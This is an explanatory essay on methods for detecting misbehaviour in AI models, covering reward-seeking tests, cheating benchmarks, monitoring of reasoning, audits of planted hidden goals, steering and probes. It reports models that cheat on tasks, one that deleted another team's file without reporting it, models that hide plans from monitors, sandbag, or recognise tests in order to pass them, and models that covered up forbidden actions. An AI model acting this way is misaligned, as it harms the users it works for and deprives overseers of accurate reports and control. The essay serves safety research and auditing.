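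The contrast is essential because in early trials, when the documents described only one authority, the models often assumed that the others would agree with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that EU law supposedly required, reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law. After adding the contrast, the researchers tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one the users and one the developer. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

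They then tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Each version had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
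| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A tester who saw only the late version with the second set of beliefs would have found it fairly honest. The results with the first set show that most of this honesty depended on the model's beliefs about what would score well. Reward-seeking also increased during training on some of the other coding and alignment tasks.

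These results come from unfinished models in situations that resemble their training, and may not apply to the version of o3 that OpenAI released or to ordinary conversation. The two sets of documents may also have differed in some way the researchers overlooked. The method requires retraining the model, so not everyone can use it. The researchers observed only behaviour, but they had to alter the weights to make that behaviour informative. They retrained the model instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, partly because a capable model might have recognised the prompt as a test.

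### Measured rates of cheating

A simpler kind of experiment gives models a chance to cheat and counts how often they do. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 per cent.

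In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Someone who didn't know about the other team would see nothing wrong with the result, so how testers set up a scenario determines which kinds of cheating they can detect.

The difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is too large to put down to chance, so the test is good evidence that some models cheat much more than others in these scenarios. It is less useful for ranking models with similar scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, but Faisal reports an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The scores also don't measure how often an agent will cheat in a company's own work, where the temptations may be different. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but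 it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

How often models cheat can depend greatly on their instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 runs checked. With ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of apparent successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. The overall rate of cheating fell from 33 to 8.5 per cent when the instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. However, four models cheated more under these stricter instructions, and some cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own computer systems.

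The average model appeared to succeed on 41.5 per cent of tasks, but these checks showed that it solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a way to make detection more reliable: plant opportunities to cheat, and have a program detect when a model uses them. Testers then don't have to rely on a person or another model to notice. The planted opportunities measure how willing a model is to cheat in known ways, but not how often it finds methods that nobody planted.

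### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out reasoning before they answer or act. This text is also behaviour, because the model produces it one token at a time, like the rest of its output. It can reveal a plan that isn't apparent from the final answer, but it isn't necessarily a complete or accurate account of the computation behind that answer.

Højmark and colleagues compared what the o3 versions wrote with what they did in tests designed to expose reward-seeking. The models wrote about their graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so searching only the written reasoning would have underestimated the reward-seeking.

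Asking a model afterwards what it did is not reliable either. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating. They said it was wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed, though some may have misunderstood the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from the same research of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, each over 475 runs. The institute detected the cheating by checking the models' actions against the rules of the task.

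Training can make written reasoning less informative without stopping the cheating it would have revealed. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks while a second model read its reasoning, and penalised signs of a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but still cheated often. A developer who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have wrongly thought the penalty was preventing cheating.

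Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on what models write in their reasoning. Following this advice removes one incentive for a model to leave things out, though a model can still reason without writing everything down. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could weaken as AI systems become more capable.

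## What inspection adds to behavioural tests

Anyone with a model's weights can look for problems in its internal activity as well as in its answers and written reasoning. Researchers test whether examining the internal activity helps by planting a secret in a model and seeing what investigators need in order to uncover it.

### Audits of a planted objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an early test of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in March 2025. They gave a language model the hidden objective of reward hacking (getting high scores in ways its developers did not intend) and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

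Two techniques from that audit need no access to the model's internals. An investigator can make a chatbot write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. A model that has learned to conceal information as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. The investigator can also remove the conversation format and have the model continue plain text. Sparse autoencoders, which do read internals, have also helped with such problems. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind counts extracting a hidden goal among the method's successes.

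In another 2025 audit, Jordan Taylor and colleagues set teams to find models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that investigators who could only observe behaviour failed to identify the sandbagging models.

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Anthropic has also built AI agents that carry out audits. In July 2025 it reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* that these agents had uncovered hidden goals. But each of these early studies used only a few models, and a tool that helps find one secret may be useless for finding another.

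### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri and colleagues made a larger comparison possible by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which a model had behaved that way. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. The stronger method rewarded evasive answers and also penalised confessions.

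The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran each tool 16 times on each model, for 896 runs in all.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Runs that found the behaviour |
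| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose opening words are already written, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

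The helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the target's replies. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator often ignored them, and it never used plain-text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Tools that use a model's internals helped only with the easier targets. On models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, the five tools averaged 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they did nearly four percentage points worse than chat alone. None matched the best behavioural tools, even in the most favourable conditions.

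Two cases show why the averages varied so much. One group of models criticised proposed AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. The number rose to 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and to 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in words. Two of the behavioural tools raised it to 15. For the models that flattered Anthropic's researchers, no tool that used internals helped. When the investigator made these models write the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to the answer in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another.

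These results are good evidence that a small AI investigator gains more from well-organised prompting than from raw information about internals, but weaker evidence about how much information the internals contain. In one model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong hint, the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have understood the hint, but it might also have got more out of the behavioural tools.

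The planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity, so a problem that develops gradually in ordinary training could be harder to see. Behavioural tests also require different levels of access. Someone using a public chatbot usually can't make it write the user's side of the conversation, so an outside auditor would need special permission from the developer to use the best tools in the table.

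### When a model recognises the test

Inspecting a model's internals has been most useful where more behavioural testing would have achieved little. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. According to Nanda's team, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

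Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. They recorded the model's activity on two prompts, one where the situation seemed to be a test and one where it didn't. Subtracting the second recording from the first gives a list of numbers called a steering vector. If two neurons had activities of (3, 1) for the test-like prompt and (1, 1) for the other, the vector would be (2, 0). Subtracting this vector from an activity of (4, 5) during a later test gives (2, 5), which should make the model less inclined to treat the situation as a test.

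With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in about 8 per cent of cases. The tests had missed this weakness, and the researchers found it without knowing much about how the model recognises tests. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, yet it worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, on which researchers had spent years.

The 8 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Steering only partly removed the model's recognition of tests, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because a disturbed model may misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. Similarly, when Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they did not have. One way to check for this is to subtract an unrelated vector of the same size and see whether the rate also rises.

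### Neurons as detectors

Developers also use a model's internal activity to monitor its conversations while it is in use, often with a probe, which is a small classifier trained on that activity. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes papers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind on making probes ready for everyday use. Checking every conversation with a separate language model can double the cost of running the system. A probe adds almost nothing to that cost because the model computes its internal activity anyway. Combining probes with a larger classifier reduced both the cost and the error rate.

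Training a probe requires labelled examples of what it should detect. In their study of neurons, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's existing neurons could be used instead, without labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple search chose neurons using the passages that most activated them, automated descriptions of the neurons, and the words they made the model more likely to produce. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

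Neurons are therefore most useful as detectors when nobody has collected examples of the thing to be detected, such as a new kind of misuse. If good labels exist, training a classifier is probably better. A neuron can be a useful detector even if it sometimes responds to other things, so this result does not depend on the dispute over whether neurons have single functions.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tried this on models with backdoors (behaviours that a particular input triggers), models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from another model through hidden signals in training data. They found neurons behind the trained behaviours and used the comparison to build auditing methods that work from the weights. Fine-tuning had largely reused functions the neurons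 already had.

Anthropic compares this approach to the "diff" tools programmers use, which pick out the 50 changed lines in a million-line program. The analogy slightly overstates how much the approach helps, because a programmer can read a changed line of code, but an auditor still has to work out what a changed neuron does. The auditor also needs the earlier model, and can't find a fault that both models share by comparing them.

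### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge by training it further, a process called unlearning. They usually check the result by asking the model questions about the subject and seeing whether its accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

Shone and Dunlap examined published models that had been trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide this knowledge instead of removing it. The methods whose effects extended beyond the text the models were trained to forget seemed to work like a backdoor, in which certain inputs switch the model to a different response while the knowledge stays in place.

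*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on three standard benchmarks by training a decoder for each layer of a model to turn that layer's activity into a written answer. Even on questions it had not seen in training, a decoder could recover the answers from the internal activity of a model that failed every multiple-choice question. The unlearning methods had mostly stopped the last steps of the model from using the information.

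*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested seven unlearning methods meant to make image classifiers forget one class of picture. The researchers froze each network and trained a single new layer on its internal activity, using the original labels. Several networks that never labelled the forgotten class correctly still contained enough information for the new layer to recognise it.

Such tests need a control, because probes can find information even in random networks. A network never trained on cats may still represent fur and whiskers, which could be enough for a new layer to learn to recognise cats. The image study therefore included networks retrained from scratch as a baseline. The relevant measure is how much more easily a probe recovers the class from an unlearned network than from a retrained one.

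Even with that reservation, inspection reveals something about unlearning that the standard behavioural test misses. This matters for safety because someone may find a prompt that brings hidden knowledge back, or restore it with a little more training. A determined tester could discover the same weakness by trying these methods, but would not know how many attempts to make before giving up.

### Estimating rare outputs

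Inspection could also help with failures too rare to appear in any practical number of tests. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center compared ways of estimating how likely such rare outputs are. They estimated how often small transformers would rank a particular token as the most likely next one, given random inputs of a certain kind. The true rates, measured by running each model about 4 billion times, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, which gives plain sampling only about a 6 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event.

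One alternative, importance sampling, picks inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects the estimate for that choice. Suppose one in 100 of the chosen inputs produces the output, and each input that does is 10 million times less likely to come up in ordinary sampling than in this altered sampling. The estimate is then 1/100 × 1/10,000,000, or one in a billion. Wu and Hilton chose inputs using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. Their method requires access to the model's weights but no understanding of what its parts do.

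The other approach modelled the internal activity. In one version, the researchers split the final activity from each run into two pieces and assumed the pieces vary independently. They could then combine any first piece with any second piece, so 65,536 runs gave about 4 billion artificial cases, some of which produced the rare output. If certain first pieces tend to occur with certain second pieces, the assumption is false and the estimate will be wrong.

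Both approaches beat plain sampling, so access to the weights was clearly useful. Importance sampling, which searches efficiently for unusual inputs, did better than trying to describe how internal activity varies. Both methods also need a precise definition of which inputs are possible and which outputs count as failures. Checking for a single token is easy, but nobody has an equally exact test for whether an answer helps someone build a weapon.

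### Tracing one answer

An auditor who finds a bad answer will usually want to know what caused it. In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features lead to a particular output. The researchers first train a replacement for the model's layers of neurons that does approximately the same job with features that are easier to read. They run a prompt through it and draw an arrow from one feature to another whenever the first contributes to the second, labelled with the size of the contribution. They then remove the weak arrows and group similar features by hand.

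For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has one path from "Dallas" to features for Texas and another from "capital" to features for naming a capital city, and the two meet at "Austin". To test this, the researchers swapped the Texas features for California features in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento". This experiment makes the explanation convincing because the graph describes only the replacement model.

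Such successes are selected examples. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which presents the main cases, estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. It says that even the successful cases capture only a small part of what the model was doing. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, adds that some of the mechanisms may come from the tools rather than the model, and that understanding the circuit for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours. If 30 words take three hours and the effort grows only in proportion to length, a 3,000-word reasoning text would take 300 hours. AI assistants can probably shorten this considerably now, but they can't recover what the replacement model leaves out.

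Anthropic's later methods provide less detail but are faster. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a way to turn a model's internal activity directly into ordinary language. The method works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it rebuilds the activity from a written explanation instead of a list of numbers. An investigator can read such an explanation much faster than a graph. But fluent text is easy to believe, and an explanation could contain enough information to rebuild the activity and still mislead a reader about what the model was doing. Investigators therefore still have to test the explanation by changing the model's activity or its prompt.

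### Partial and complete understanding

Nanda's team turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering in December 2025 for several reasons. They were disappointed with progress, including their own, and found that most existing methods worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools. They also saw no sign that the substantial errors in sparse autoencoders would go away, or that networks designed to be readable would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

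The team had also concluded that it was measuring the wrong things. For much of 2024 it tried to reduce the errors of sparse autoencoders, but nobody could say how small the errors needed to be. It learned more by trying the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, the researchers had expected classifiers built from interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The researchers now recommend choosing a task with a clear result, such as finding a planted goal, and trying simple methods first. They acknowledge that such a task can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to sentences like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss real deception.

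People on both sides criticised the decision. One commenter on the post argued that important discoveries seldom come from planning for practical benefits, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. Another, who had doubted this kind of research for years, thought the disappointing outcome had been entirely foreseeable. A third replied to the first that nearly all progress comes from small improvements.

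Some researchers still seek more complete explanations. Cammarata thinks the prospects for these are far better than he had feared, because researchers can study a network's own neurons without first untangling them. The Alignment Research Center is still looking for a mathematical way to estimate what a network does from its weights. But Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models' mechanisms fully, but over the past year has turned mostly to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

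I think the evidence favours this change for anyone trying to find faults in current models. Steering exposed a weakness in Sonnet 4.5 while most of the model remained unexplained, and complete explanations exist so far only for very small networks. However, partial methods can't show that a model has no faults, which is the main reason people wanted complete explanations. An auditor who finds features for deception and confirms by experiment that they affect the model's answers has learned something definite, but one who finds nothing may have missed the relevant part of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect explanations among the main risks of this research.

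### Internals in release decisions

Companies now inspect models' internals both to assess models before release and to investigate incidents afterwards. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that concealed its sabotage would be a harder test. Lindsey describes growing demand for investigations of real incidents, including cases in which Claude models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know how a model interpreted its situation when it acted, which its written reasoning may not show.

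This problem has become more urgent as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants to improve and deploy monitors that read internal activity. Developers could make these monitors unreliable, as they can written reasoning, by training a model against them until it misbehaves in ways they don't detect.

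In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named Goodfire, where Cammarata works, as one of four outside organisations that will assess its models from within the company, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Goodfire specialises in studying models' internals, and this arrangement gives it access that outsiders rarely have. But The Information has reported talks that could lead to OpenAI buying Goodfire, which gives Goodfire a reason to avoid displeasing OpenAI.
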